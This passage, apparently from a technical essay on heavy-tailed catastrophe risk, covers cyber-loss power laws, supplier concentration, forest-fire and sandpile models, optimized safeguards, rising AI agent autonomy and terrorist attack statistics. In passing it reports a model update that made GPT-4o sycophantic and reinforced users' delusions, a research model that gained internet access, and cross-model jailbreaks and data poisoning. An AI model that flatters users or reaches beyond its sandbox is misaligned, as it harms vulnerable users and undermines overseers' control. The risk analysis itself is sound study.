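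By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a finite mean loss in complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities. Its complainants include many individuals and small firms. If the tail of the losses comes from the sizes of the victims, a population without giant companies should have a lighter tail. The difference could also come from reporting, since a commercial database built from news and public records is likely to pick up the most expensive cases.

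### Simon's model of unequal suppliers

If organisation sizes explain breach sizes, we still need to explain why organisations are so unequal in size. One answer is preferential attachment, and the economist Herbert Simon published a simple model of it in 1955. In the model applied to suppliers, customers arrive one at a time. With probability p, a new customer starts a new supplier and becomes its first customer. Otherwise, the new customer joins an existing supplier, chosen with probability proportional to its number of customers.

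1. Suppose t customers have arrived and a supplier has k of them. The chance that it gains the next one is (1 − p) · k/t.
2. On average its size therefore grows as dk/dt = (1 − p) · k/t. If it began when customer number t_0 arrived, its size is now k = (t/t_0)^(1 − p).
3. It has more than k customers only if t_0 was less than t · k^(−1/(1 − p)). Founding dates are spread evenly over the arrivals, so the share of suppliers founded that early is k^(−1/(1 − p)).

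The sizes therefore have a power-law tail with a = 1/(1 − p). This is the same calculation as for worms, where a = s/g. If we measure time by the logarithm of t, suppliers grow exponentially at rate 1 − p, and the chance that a supplier is older than a given age falls exponentially at rate 1. When few newcomers start suppliers of their own, p is small and a is just above 1, which is close to Zipf's law.

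The sizes of losses also depend on which suppliers fail. If every supplier is equally likely to fail and a failure affects all its customers, loss sizes have the same tail exponent as supplier sizes, a = 1/(1 − p). But each customer may add the same chance of failure, for example by making an unusual request that exposes a bug. A supplier with 1,000 customers then fails 1,000 times as often as a supplier with one. The density of suppliers with k customers falls as k^(−(a + 1)). Weighting it by k gives k^(−a), so the tail exponent of losses drops by one, to p/(1 − p).

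| p | a if all suppliers fail equally often | Chance that a failure affects over 1,000 customers | a if failures are proportional to size | Chance that a failure affects over 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1 in 1,100 | 0.01 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1 in 2,200 | 0.11 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

(The derivation treats size as continuous, which can put these chances out by up to a factor of two.)

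With an exponent as low as 0.01, nearly every failure hits a very large supplier, and only the size of the market limits the loss. Real suppliers probably lie between the two extremes, because a larger supplier has more customers who could trigger a fault but can also spend more on preventing faults. If the chance of failure grows as size to the power h, the exponent drops by h instead of by one.

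The model is sensitive to how strongly customers prefer large suppliers. If a supplier's attractiveness grows faster than its size, one supplier can end up with nearly all the customers. If attractiveness grows more slowly than size, the distribution of supplier sizes falls off faster than any power law.

### How reassuring the insurance data are

Henderson and colleagues studied more than 150 events in insurance claims. Four cost over $1 billion, and all four reached their victims through a shared supplier's widely used product or service: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global (which supplies software to car dealers) and CrowdStrike. The study's exponent for the number of victims, 0.74, is close to the 0.7 for breaches. Simon's model with a small p could reproduce it if a supplier with ten times as many customers failed about 1.9 times as often, but many other processes could too.

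Henderson and colleagues conclude that a cyber loss 100 times the size of MOVEit would be "by no means crippling" to the global insurance market. They estimate that one such event would occur every 206 years and cost about $200 billion, because they round MOVEit's cost up to $2 billion. By comparison, five natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $100 billion each, and two of them cost more than $200 billion.

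But the 206-year figure is an average that a few very long estimates pull upwards. If the estimates were lognormal with that mean and their standard deviation of 621 years, their median would be about 65 years. The best single fit, with a = 0.74, also gives a shorter interval, about 127 years. It makes an event 100 times larger than MOVEit about 30 times rarer, and the paper's estimate for an event the size of MOVEit is one every 4.2 years.

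The study's forecast can also be checked against past losses. It predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about once every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, a published catalogue of cyber catastrophes contains nine such events, each costing at least $10 billion, since 1998. Henderson and colleagues respond that most of the catalogue's losses came before 2005, and that only one event since then cost ten times as much as CrowdStrike, which the catalogue puts at $1.7 billion. The forecast therefore looks reasonable if future losses resemble those of the past 20 years, but much too low if losses like those around 2000 could return.

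More seriously, the mean is infinite without a cutoff. Their figures imply that events with losses between $2 billion and $200 billion cost about $3.1 billion a year on average. If the power law continues to $2 trillion, the average rises to $6.8 billion a year, with more than half from events larger than $200 billion. The insurance market may well be able to absorb a $200 billion loss, but the claims provide no evidence that losses stop there.

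### One change that reaches every user

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply the models for over 80% of deployments. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The paper also reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. It adds that nobody systematically tracks how many working agents depend on the same provider, so these shares are only a rough guide to how many agents could fail together.

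Concentration on this scale makes common-mode failures possible, in which one event affects every company using a model at the same moment. Examples in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) include an update that makes a model invent answers to some kinds of question, a security flaw in the software that runs it, and a regulator's order to withdraw it. Insurers rely on losses being independent, so that customers are unlikely to all have a bad year together. Leung and colleagues argue that an insurer would have to charge more to cover this risk than customers would plausibly pay.

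CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 was of this kind, though AI did not cause it. The company's security software runs on computers in airlines, hospitals and banks, and one faulty update crashed Windows machines around the world without any machine infecting another. Estimates of the cost differ widely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest American companies alone, over three times the catalogue's figure for the whole event.

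The closest AI example so far did far less visible damage. In 2025, OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. The change also reinforced some users' delusions. The model kept working, and most conversations were probably harmless. But one decision altered the behaviour of a product used by a vast number of people, including those most likely to be harmed by flattery.

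AI companies can also suffer ordinary data breaches. A provider that keeps its users' conversations holds a store of records like those of the large web companies, so the same explanation applies to its breaches.

### A power law or a cluster near the maximum

Three suppliers are too few for Simon's model to produce a power law. The power-law tail comes from a steady supply of new entrants, and few companies can enter because training a leading AI model costs so much. If no new suppliers enter (p is zero) and three suppliers start with one customer each, every division of the market is equally likely in the long run. The largest supplier ends up with 61% of the customers on average, the second with 28% and the smallest with 11%. A failure that takes down a whole supplier would then usually affect between a tenth and two thirds of the market.

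Losses from such failures would cluster near the maximum instead of becoming rarer towards it. They would still differ in size, mostly because some faults do more harm per user than others. Since each failure would affect about the same large number of users, that number would raise the typical loss without changing a. The losses would have a heavy tail only if the harm per user did.

Concentration does not necessarily raise the average loss. Suppose every provider independently has a 2% chance each year of a failure that affects all its customers. The expected share of customers affected is 2% a year whether the market has three equal providers or 300. The chance that at least a third of all customers are affected in a given year is about 6% with three providers and practically zero with 300, though an average of six of the 300 fail each year. Large providers may also be more reliable than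 small ones. The case against concentration is strongest where harm rises faster than the number of users affected, as it would if every hospital in a region lost the same service at once.

Thousands of companies also build applications on these few models, and their sizes may well follow a power law. A record of losses across the whole market would then include both application failures and model failures. Suppose that 1,000 application failures a year affect at least 100 users each, and that their sizes follow a power law with a = 1. The power law then predicts a failure affecting at least 10 million users once a century. Now suppose that three model providers have 10 million users each, and that one of them has a total failure every ten years on average. Losses of that size are then about ten times as common as the power law predicts. The power law also predicts a loss of at least 100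 million users once in 1,000 years, which is impossible because the market has only 30 million users.

An analyst who had seen only application failures would therefore underestimate the chance of a loss near the maximum and overestimate the chance of anything beyond it. Data on more small failures would not help, because small failures come from different companies than large ones do and have different causes. The analyst would learn more from the number of users who depend on each provider and from the record of provider-wide faults, even if that record were short.

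### Backup providers, staged releases and quick reversal

Most application developers keep a second model provider ready to take over, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. This helps when a service goes down, but Leung and colleagues point out that the second provider must actually have the capacity available. Suppose three providers each carry 27% of all work and smaller ones carry the remaining 19%. If one of the three fails, the remaining providers need 37% spare capacity to take over all its work. With only 15%, they can take over about two fifths of it.

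A backup is also little use if nobody notices the fault. Software can easily detect that a provider has stopped answering and switch to another, but detecting that its answers have become slightly worse is much harder. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed any check that only tested whether the service was running. To catch such a fault, a company would have to compare answers from different models regularly, which costs money every day to guard against a rare problem.

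Staged releases can turn a cluster of very large losses into a tail. Suppose a provider gives an update to 1% of users, then to 10%, and finally to everyone, and has a chance q of catching a fault at each of the first two stages. The chance that the fault goes beyond 1% of users is 1 − q, and the chance that it reaches everyone is (1 − q)². Each tenfold increase in reach therefore multiplies the probability by 1 − q, as in a power law with tail exponent a = −log10(1 − q).

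| Chance of catching a fault at each stage | a | Chance of reaching everyone | Average share of users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 25% | 28% |
| 90% | 1 | 1% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |

This calculation assumes each stage has an independent chance of catching the fault. In practice, a fault that is hard to see among 1% of users is probably hard to see among 10%. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and have a 99% chance of being caught at each stage, while the other half are subtle and have a 10% chance. About 40% of faults would then reach everyone, but using the average chance of 54.5% for every fault would give only 21%. Staging is also least effective against harms that take time to appear. A change that slowly encourages dependence or delusion could pass through every stage before anyone had evidence against it.

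A faulty update is easier to reverse quickly for AI than for most software, because a provider that runs the model on its own computers can restore the old version for everyone at once. If a faulty model does harm at a steady rate, reversing the update in one day instead of seven cuts the loss by six sevenths. Random delays in noticing the fault add only a thin tail to the distribution of losses, as with a trading system that loses money steadily until someone stops it.

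Reversing a faulty update helps much less when the harm is immediate. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in under an hour and a half, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. AI agents that can delete files or send payments could cause similar damage. Restoring the previous model would stop further mistakes but would not recover the files or the money, so the loss would depend on how much the agents had done before the switch.

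*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that hidden flaws have less time to accumulate losses when companies rebuild much of their technology every few months. But each change can also introduce a new flaw. If one update in 1,000 carried a serious fault, a provider that released four updates a year would introduce a serious fault every 250 years on average, and a provider that released 50 would introduce one every 20 years.

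None of these defences works well against a flaw that several providers share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists poisoned training data, prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models, and weaknesses in protocols that nearly all agents use to connect to other software. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks by July 2026, but none had caused a major loss. If one did, switching to another provider would not help, and the cutoff would be the whole market instead of one company's share.

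## Forest fires and self-organized criticality

Cascades become very large only when the branching ratio is close to one, and it would be odd if many unrelated systems happened to have that ratio. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems move toward it by themselves, which they called self-organized criticality. They illustrated the idea with a pile of sand, and others soon applied it to forest fires. If AI followed the same pattern, making agents safer would reduce accidents only temporarily, because people would trust the agents with more until the accidents returned.

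### The sandpile

Anyone with squared paper and a handful of counters can run the sandpile.

1. Draw a grid and drop one grain on a square chosen at random.
2. If a square holds four or more grains, it topples. Move one grain to each of its four neighbours, and discard any grain that crosses the edge of the grid.
3. Repeat step 2 until every square holds three grains or fewer. The number of topplings is the size of the avalanche.
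4. Go back to step 1.

At first most grains stay where they land. Suppose that later every square of a three-by-three grid holds three grains, and the next grain lands in the middle. The middle square topples and sets off the four squares beside it, which set off the corners and the middle again. The avalanche ends after ten topplings, and 12 of the 28 grains have left the grid. If the middle square had held two grains, the extra grain would not have set off any topplings.

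Toppling never destroys a grain, so in the long run one grain must leave for each one added, and grains can leave only by moving square by square to the edge. Each added grain causes about 360 topplings on average on a grid of 100 by 100, and about 35,000 on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. The average avalanche therefore grows with the area of the grid. Sand builds up when the pile holds too little, because avalanches die out early, and avalanches carry sand away when it holds too much. The pile settles where each toppling causes, on average, just under one more.

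*Optimization by Self-Organized Criticality* explains that the same rule works on any network if each point topples once it holds more grains than it has links. It also notes that some real sandpiles do not behave this way.

### The forest-fire model

Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl published the standard forest-fire model in 1992. It also runs on squared paper.

1. In each round, plant a tree in each empty square with a small probability p.
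2. Let lightning strike each tree with a much smaller probability f.
3. Burn every struck tree, along with all the trees connected to it through neighbouring squares. Clear those squares before the next round.

When trees are sparse, lightning burns only small clumps. As more trees grow, the clumps join up. If trees filled the squares of a very large grid at random, a single clump could stretch across it once about 59% of the squares were full. Fires keep breaking up the biggest clumps, and new growth joins them again.

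The average size of a fire follows from the fact that, in the long run, as many trees must burn as grow. If a share ρ of the squares hold trees, new growth per square in each round is p(1 − ρ), and burning is fρ times the average fire. Setting these equal gives

average fire = (p/f) · (1 − ρ)/ρ

When 40% of the squares are full and p is 1,000 times f, the average fire burns 1,500 trees. In simulations, fire sizes are close to a power law with an exponent a of about 0.19, up to a cutoff set by the size of the grid.

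The sandpile and forest-fire models both need slow loading, fast release and thresholds that let stress build up without immediate consequences. Grains must arrive slowly enough for each avalanche to finish before the next begins, and trees must grow slowly compared with the time a fire takes to burn. A square with three grains stays as still as an empty one, and a dense forest stands until something lights it. If sand slid off the grid as soon as it landed, large avalanches would be impossible.

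Physicists have since found that the forest-fire model only approximates a critical state. Fire destroys trees, whereas toppling in a sandpile only moves grains. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) reports that the forest-fire model's power law spans only a few factors of ten. Pruessner and Jensen ran large simulations for *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model* and found that the model keeps a characteristic scale. *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model* concludes that all the scaling laws proposed for the model seem to be temporary, fading as lightning becomes rarer.

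In *The Forest Fire Model Revisited*, Palmieri and Jensen (2017) count it in the model's favour that it fluctuates near a critical point without settling on it, because rainfall and brain activity seem to do the same. A power law that holds over a few factors of ten is still useful for estimating risk, but it does not justify extrapolating beyond that range.

### What fire records show

In *Forest fires*, Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998) found that the areas burned by real fires followed power laws over many orders of magnitude. They concluded that small and medium fires could be used to estimate the risk of large ones, as small earthquakes are for large earthquakes. According to Scientific American, a later study by Malamud and others of more than 88,000 American fires between 1970 and 2000 also found power laws, with relatively more large fires towards the west.

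Other researchers doubt that one power law fits fires of all sizes. Lin and Rinaldi (2010), in *A derivation of the statistical characteristics of forest fires*, point out that even the early plots bend, and that some records need two or three power laws, with the steepest for the largest fires. For those records, extending the line fitted to small fires would overestimate the risk of large ones. In their model, many small fires burn only the undergrowth while large ones also burn the trees, so a bend could mean that the record mixes two kinds of fire.

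*Seeing through noise in power laws* (Lin and Newberry, 2023) reports the most demanding test, using data on 203,784 American fires. The standard fitting procedure kept only the 520 fires larger than 6,324 acres, or 0.3% of the total, and these passed the usual test of fit (p = 0.26). Lin and Newberry then sorted them into four bins, each covering a fourfold range of sizes, which hides small irregularities and makes an overall bend easier to detect. The power law now failed (p = 0.01). Even a pass would not have met Roman and Bertolotti's standard, because the largest fire was only 65 times the threshold and they require a factor of 100.

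Large fires cause most of the damage. *Spatial and temporal pattern of wildfires in California from 2000 to 2019* cites studies in which 1% of fires caused 90% of the damage. But this figure is weak evidence about the exponent, because it fits both a power law with a = 1.02 and no cutoff and one with a = 0.5 that stops at a million times the smallest fire.

### Whether putting out small fires causes large ones

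In the forest-fire model, putting out a fire as soon as it starts has the same effect as removing a lightning strike. If firefighters stop nine fires in ten, f falls to a tenth of its old value. The fires that escape are then ten times larger on average, provided the density of trees stays the same. The total area burned does not fall, because every tree that grows must still burn eventually. *Fire spread simulations using Cell2Fire on synthetic and real landscapes* lists fuel from decades of fire exclusion, along with climate change, among the reasons for today's catastrophic fires, which is a common view.

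The best-known evidence against this view comes from California's shrublands, where Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999), in *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes*, found that fires had not become larger since 1910 and that the area burned had not declined. They suggest that firefighters had offset the extra fires started by a growing population. If so, the evidence is weaker, because f hardly changed and the model also predicts no change in fire size.

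Their other finding, that large fires did not depend on old vegetation, is harder to reconcile with the model. It suggests that shrubland that burned recently may offer little protection. If young growth burns as readily as old, the land does not store stress for long. The claim may still hold in dry pine forests, where frequent small fires once cleared the undergrowth.

The study of California fires from 2000 to 2019 found that the distribution of fire sizes had changed little from the previous 80 years. But firefighters were at work for most of both periods, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect.

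### Highly optimized tolerance

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Jean Carlson and John Doyle propose a rival explanation in which power laws come from good design. They imagine a forester who knows where sparks tend to land and arranges firebreaks to save as many trees as possible. Firebreaks take up space that could hold trees, so the forester puts many where sparks are common and few where sparks are rare. The largest fires then start where sparks are rare, because there are few firebreaks to stop them.

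The general version concerns a designer who must divide a fixed amount of protection among known hazards.

1. Hazard i strikes with probability p_i and receives protection r_i. If it strikes, the loss is r_i^(−β), where β measures how quickly protection reduces the loss.
2. The designer minimizes the expected loss, Σ p_i r_i^(−β), while keeping Σ r_i equal to the budget R.
3. At the best division, moving a little protection from one hazard to another gains nothing. The marginal benefit, β p_i r_i^(−β − 1), must therefore equal the same number λ for every hazard.
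4. Solving for r_i gives r_i = (β p_i / λ)^(1/(1 + β)). Likelier hazards get more protection, but less than in proportion to their probability.
5. The loss from hazard i is therefore proportional to p_i^(−β/(1 + β)). Turned round, p_i is proportional to loss^(−(1 + 1/β)).

Rare hazards therefore cause large losses because the designer rightly devoted few resources to them. For firebreaks on flat land, β is 2, since doubling the number of breaks in each direction cuts the size of the patches to a quarter. A hazard 1,000 times rarer than another then gets a tenth of the resources and does 100 times the damage when it strikes.

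The tail exponent also depends on how many hazards there are of each size. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, assume that hazards are spread evenly over the scale of losses. A band of losses 100 times larger and 100 times wider then contains 100 times as many hazards. Each hazard is 1,000 times less likely, so losses in that band are only ten times rarer overall, which gives a tail exponent of a = 1/β = 1/2.

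That is close to the exponent measured for real fires. But Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of the theory in which the density of firebreaks varies smoothly across the forest, and got a = 3/2 instead. Manning and colleagues show that the higher exponent applies when barriers are plentiful and the lower one when they are scarce. Because the theory allows either value, the match with real fires gives it only modest support.

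*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle obtain a power law only by assuming other power laws, such as the r_i^(−β) in step 1. This is a fair criticism of the exponent, but the link between rarity and size does not depend on that formula. If each unit of protection instead cut the loss by a fixed percentage, the same calculation would make the loss proportional to 1/p_i. Hazards below a certain probability would get no protection and would all cause the maximum loss.

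According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), the two theories differ mainly in how they explain catastrophes. In the forest-fire model, a large fire starts the same way as a small one but happens to reach a bigger clump of trees, while in a designed forest it starts where there is little protection. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* adds that the forest doesn't need an actual designer, since vegetation can adapt to the fires that usually occur.

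Optimized systems are also fragile to changes that would hardly affect random ones. When Carlson and Doyle moved the sparks from their expected places to random ones, large fires became more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak could also let a fire through to the next patch.

At least in this model, the forester can make the largest fires far rarer while leaving only slightly fewer trees standing. Newman and colleagues made the forester averse to large fires as well as to a high average loss. On a 128 by 128 grid, the share of land with trees still standing after a fire fell from 90.4% without that aversion to large fires to 90.0% with moderate aversion and 88.8% with strong aversion.

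### A grid that returns to its limit

In the early 2000s Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues built a model of a power grid in which demand rises a little each year. Occasionally a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, and some of those overload and fail too. After a blackout, engineers increase the capacity of the lines that failed. The more heavily loaded the grid is, the more blackouts it has and the more upgrades it gets, so it tends towards a load at which blackouts of all sizes occur.

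If demand grows by 2% a year and engineers add 5% to a line's capacity after each failure, the average line must fail once every two and a half years for capacity to keep up. Doubling the size of each upgrade lengthens this to five years. If engineers instead add 1.5% a year in advance, the upgrades after failures need to add only the other 0.5%. With 5% upgrades, the average line then fails once in ten years.

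The drift therefore depends on learning mainly from failure. In a related model of a transmission network, Heiko Hoffmann and David Payton (2014) found that upgrading lines at random, much like preventive maintenance, suppressed the critical state.

### Autonomy that grows until an accident

In AI, the equivalent of rising demand would be rising autonomy, meaning that agents may do more before a person checks their work. Suppose a company lets its agents take 5% more unapproved actions each month and halves the number after every accident. Growth and cuts balance when accidents happen about once every 14 months. Safer agents would not change that interval in the long run. The company would keep increasing their autonomy until accidents were as frequent as before, and each accident might then do more damage.

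Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some evidence of the growth, based on use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced some approvals with active supervision, so the rise in unapproved actions overstates the rise in risk.

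OpenAI may have pulled back twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by reward), Axios reported. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

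The September pause fits the grid model quite well. After a failure, OpenAI strengthened the part that had failed and resumed training. The pause followed an incident with no reported large loss, which is encouraging because a company that reacts to near misses can correct itself before serious harm. But two pauses at one company are too few to establish a cycle, and the August pause is an example only if a failure prompted it.

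Even a regular cycle of growth and retreat would not by itself produce a power law. In the sandpile, each avalanche relieves only the squares it reaches. This leaves a patchwork of stressed and relaxed areas, which allows avalanches of every size. An AI provider, however, can tighten permissions for all its customers on the same day. If every accident led to cuts everywhere, risk would rise and fall across the whole market at once. The result could be a series of similar accidents rather than a few enormous ones among many small ones. A patchwork is more likely where thousands of companies set their own permissions and respond only to their own accidents.

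AI does seem to meet the other conditions. Agents can do damage in seconds, while their permissions grow over months. Stress can also build up unseen, for example when an agent keeps access to a payment system it no longer needs. For large losses, failures would also have to spread from one company's agents to another's, and greater autonomy would have to push that branching ratio towards one.

### Safeguards built for known failures

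Highly optimized tolerance doesn't need such a cycle. It only requires developers to put their safety effort where they expect the most harm, as any sensible developer does. Suppose a company faces two hazards, one 100 times as likely as the other, and β is 1. A plan tuned to minimize expected loss gives the common hazard ten times as much protection as the rare one, so the rare one does ten times as much damage when it occurs. The table compares this tuned plan with one that divides the same budget equally. Losses are in units of the common hazard's loss under the tuned plan.

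| Division of protection | Average loss if frequencies are as expected | Average loss if both hazards become equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the expected frequencies | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Equal | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The tuned plan cuts the average loss by about 40% if the forecast is right but triples it if the two hazards become equally common. Such shifts are a particular worry with AI because new abilities and uses change which failures are likely. Attackers can also look for the places with the least protection.

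Some published results are consistent with this pattern. Schwarzer and Niekum, for instance, found that common test inputs gave little warning of the worst failures. However, a model may fail badly on rare inputs because it saw few of them in training, even if no developer traded one protection against another. Showing that the trade-off is responsible would require data on what developers spent.

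The two theories make different predictions that researchers could test.

| | Self-organized criticality | Highly optimized tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| When large losses occur | After autonomy has built up | When a rare hazard strikes |
| Effect of a safer model | More autonomy, then similar accidents | Smaller losses from the hazards it addresses |
| Data needed | Each organisation's permissions over time, with dates and costs of accidents | Frequency, safety spending and loss for each type of failure |
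| Result that would support it | Permissions fall after accidents, and losses are larger when permissions are high | Rarer types get less spending and cause larger losses, with the slopes that β implies |

Anthropic's study supplies part of the first data set but does not link changes in autonomy to accidents. The second data set would be harder to collect, because one safeguard often protects against many failures and companies rarely publish what they spend on each. General limits, such as a cap on what an agent can pay out in a day, deserve more weight than they would get in a plan optimized for known hazards. They serve the same purpose as the forester's aversion to large fires, and they work even against hazards nobody has listed.

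### When crossing a threshold gives a power law

Perrier argues that AI losses follow a power law without either build-up or design. Some quantity that drives risk, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, fluctuates at random. The system is safe and the loss is zero until this quantity crosses a critical threshold, when the system jumps to a harmful state. Perrier concludes that the chance of a very large loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses have a tail like a power law.

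The argument works if the loss grows without limit as the driving quantity approaches the threshold. Suppose the loss is Y = D^(−k), where D is the distance past the threshold. The loss exceeds y only when D is less than y^(−1/k). If D is about equally likely to take any small value, the probability that the loss exceeds y is proportional to y^(−1/k), so the tail exponent is a = 1/k. The power law requires only that the driving quantity have some chance of falling just past the threshold, whatever its overall distribution.

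The paper's theorem has the inequality the wrong way round for this case. It treats the loss as exceeding y when D is greater than an amount that shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of exceeding y would then approach the chance of crossing the threshold instead of zero, which is impossible if losses are finite. A simple upper limit still holds. If every loss requires a crossing, then a loss of any size is at most as likely as a crossing, so keeping the driving quantity well below the threshold is worthwhile whatever the shape of the tail.

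The paper's worked example does not give the promised result. It uses a fold, the simplest kind of sudden change in catastrophe theory. In this example, the harmful state grows as the square root of D, so the loss is smallest at the threshold and rises beyond it. A very large loss needs a very large D, so the tail of the losses comes from the tail of D. The formula chosen for the fold also has no stable safe state below the threshold, although the theory assumes one.

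| Loss at distance D past the threshold | Distribution of D | Tail of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1/D | Any with a positive density at zero | Power law, a = 1 |
| 1/D² | Any with a positive density at zero | Power law, a = 1/2 |
| D (fold, loss grows as the square of the state) | Exponential | Thin |
| D (fold, loss grows as the square of the state) | Power law with exponent b | Power law, a = b |
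| Constant | Any | None, because all losses are equal |

For AI, cascades are one candidate for losses that grow without limit near a threshold. Their average size is 1/(1 − m), which has the 1/D form as m approaches one from below, until the number of connected agents limits it. An agent that suddenly becomes able to defeat one safeguard looks more like the last row, since the damage depends on what that safeguard protected. Developers could tell these cases apart by raising autonomy in steps in a sealed test environment and recording the average damage at each step. If damage rises faster and faster as autonomy approaches a certain level, small errors in setting permissions could greatly increase the damage. If it rises steadily, the largest losses will depend on how much autonomy people are willing to allow.

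## Terrorist attacks and adversaries who choose the size of the harm

Unlike a forest fire, a terrorist can choose to strike where the harm will be greatest, such as the most crowded part of a city. The size of an intentional harm depends on how much harm the attacker wants to do, how long they prepare and whether anyone stops them first. Terrorism is useful for studying this because researchers have recorded the death tolls of thousands of attacks. There is much less evidence on people who misuse AI, and most of it concerns hacking.

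### Deaths in terrorist attacks and wars

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied more than 28,000 attacks around the world between 1968 and June 2006, of which 10,878 injured or killed at least one person. For attacks that killed 12 people or more, the number of deaths followed a power law with a = 1.38 ± 0.06. (They print the density exponent, 2.38.)

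At that exponent, about 1 in 1,800 attacks with at least 12 deaths should kill 2,749 people or more, the toll they give for New York on 11 September 2001. The data contain 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, so the chance of seeing at least one that deadly was about 26%. Statistically, the attack was unusual but doesn't need a different explanation from the smaller ones. Their tests also rejected a lognormal distribution, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman could not rule one out for terrorist attacks in a comparison of 24 data sets, so the odds of still larger attacks remain uncertain.

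Wars have a heavier tail. At Newman's a = 0.80, a war ten times larger is only about 6 times rarer, and the mean is infinite without a cutoff. Under the fitted power law for terrorism, attacks that kill at least 12 people kill 44 on average. (The measures differ, since Newman's data divide battle deaths by population.)

The exponent for terrorism also varies with the weapon and the country. In this table, size means the number of people killed or injured.

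| Attacks | Number | Most casualties | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explosives | 4,869 | 5,213 | 1.52 |
| With firearms | 4,603 | 1,058 | 1.37 |
| With knives | 254 | 107 | 1.6 |
| With fire | 133 | 1,200 | 0.9 |
| With chemical or biological agents | 19 | 5,012 | 0.5 |
| In the 30 OECD countries | 1,244 | 5,012 | 1.02 |
| In all other countries | 9,634 | 5,213 | 1.51 |

Chemical and biological agents account for only 0.2% of the attacks. But if their exponent is 0.5, an attack with 7,000 casualties is about as likely to involve them as explosives, and a larger one is more likely to. Nineteen attacks are far too few to establish this, and according to the paper, the casualty figure for the largest, in Tokyo, is too high. Still, in any mixture of power laws, the component with the smallest exponent accounts for most of the events above some size, however rare it is overall. If AI helped a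 few more groups to use an unusually destructive weapon, the chance of the very largest attacks could rise a lot while the total number of attacks hardly changed.

Changes in how attacks are recorded can also change the exponent. It was about 1 for most of the first 30 years, then rose to about 1.5 after 1998, when the database began to include many more domestic attacks. The paper suggests that the earlier records had missed many of these, which made large attacks look more common than they were.

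Knowing where attacks are likely is little help in predicting how deadly they will be. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch took a published statistical model that predicts the number of attacks from features of a country, such as its political system and history of terrorism, and used it to predict deaths. It predicted fewer than 10 deaths for every attack.

### Planning and the risk of interception

To explain the power law, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch adapt Reed and Hughes's model of growth that stops at random.

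1. The number of people an attack could kill grows exponentially with planning time, at rate g, because each month of work builds on the months before.
2. In each month, there is a constant chance s that the authorities stop the plot or that the plotters give up.
3. The plotters carry out only the attacks that survive this long. Larger attacks take longer to plan, so fewer of them survive.

The tail exponent is therefore the interception rate divided by the severity growth rate, a = s/g, as it was for worms.

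The paper's formula is confusing because its labels are swapped. The paper gives the density exponent as 1 − κ/λ, and describes κ as the rate at which severity grows and λ, a negative number, as the rate at which plots drop out. Taken literally, these labels imply that large attacks become rarer when planning becomes more productive. The derivation works if the size of κ is the interception rate and the size of λ is the growth rate. This reading also fits the paper's suggestion that states probably have a slight advantage over terrorists, which would put a just above 1.

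The attacks of 11 September give a rough idea of the rates. Planning reportedly began in 1996. If the plot could have killed one person at the start and 2,749 after five years, its severity doubled every 5.3 months. With a = 1.38, the average plot would survive for 5.5 months. One successful attack is a poor basis for estimating either rate. Clauset and Young concede in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, an earlier version of the work, that measuring the rates may be quite difficult.

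Unlike a worm, which has already done damage by the time someone stops it, an intercepted plot does no damage. To get a = s/g, we must therefore assume that terrorists begin long and short plots about equally often. If the number of plots instead falls exponentially with their intended length, at rate q, the exponent becomes (s + q)/g. Part of the 1.38 could then reflect a preference for quick attacks rather than the work of the police.

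The model also does not let terrorists choose the best time to strike. A plot of length t has a severity proportional to e^(gt) and a chance e^(−st) of surviving, so expected deaths are proportional to e^((g − s)t). If s is greater than g, every extra month lowers expected deaths, and terrorists who wanted to maximise them would strike at once. If g is greater than s, they would wait until their money, weapon or target kept the attack from growing further. Real attacks vary so much in size that terrorists probably either do not make this calculation or face very different rates from one another. An attacker who did make it would switch abruptly between striking at once and waiting as a passed through 1.

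### Merging groups and city sizes

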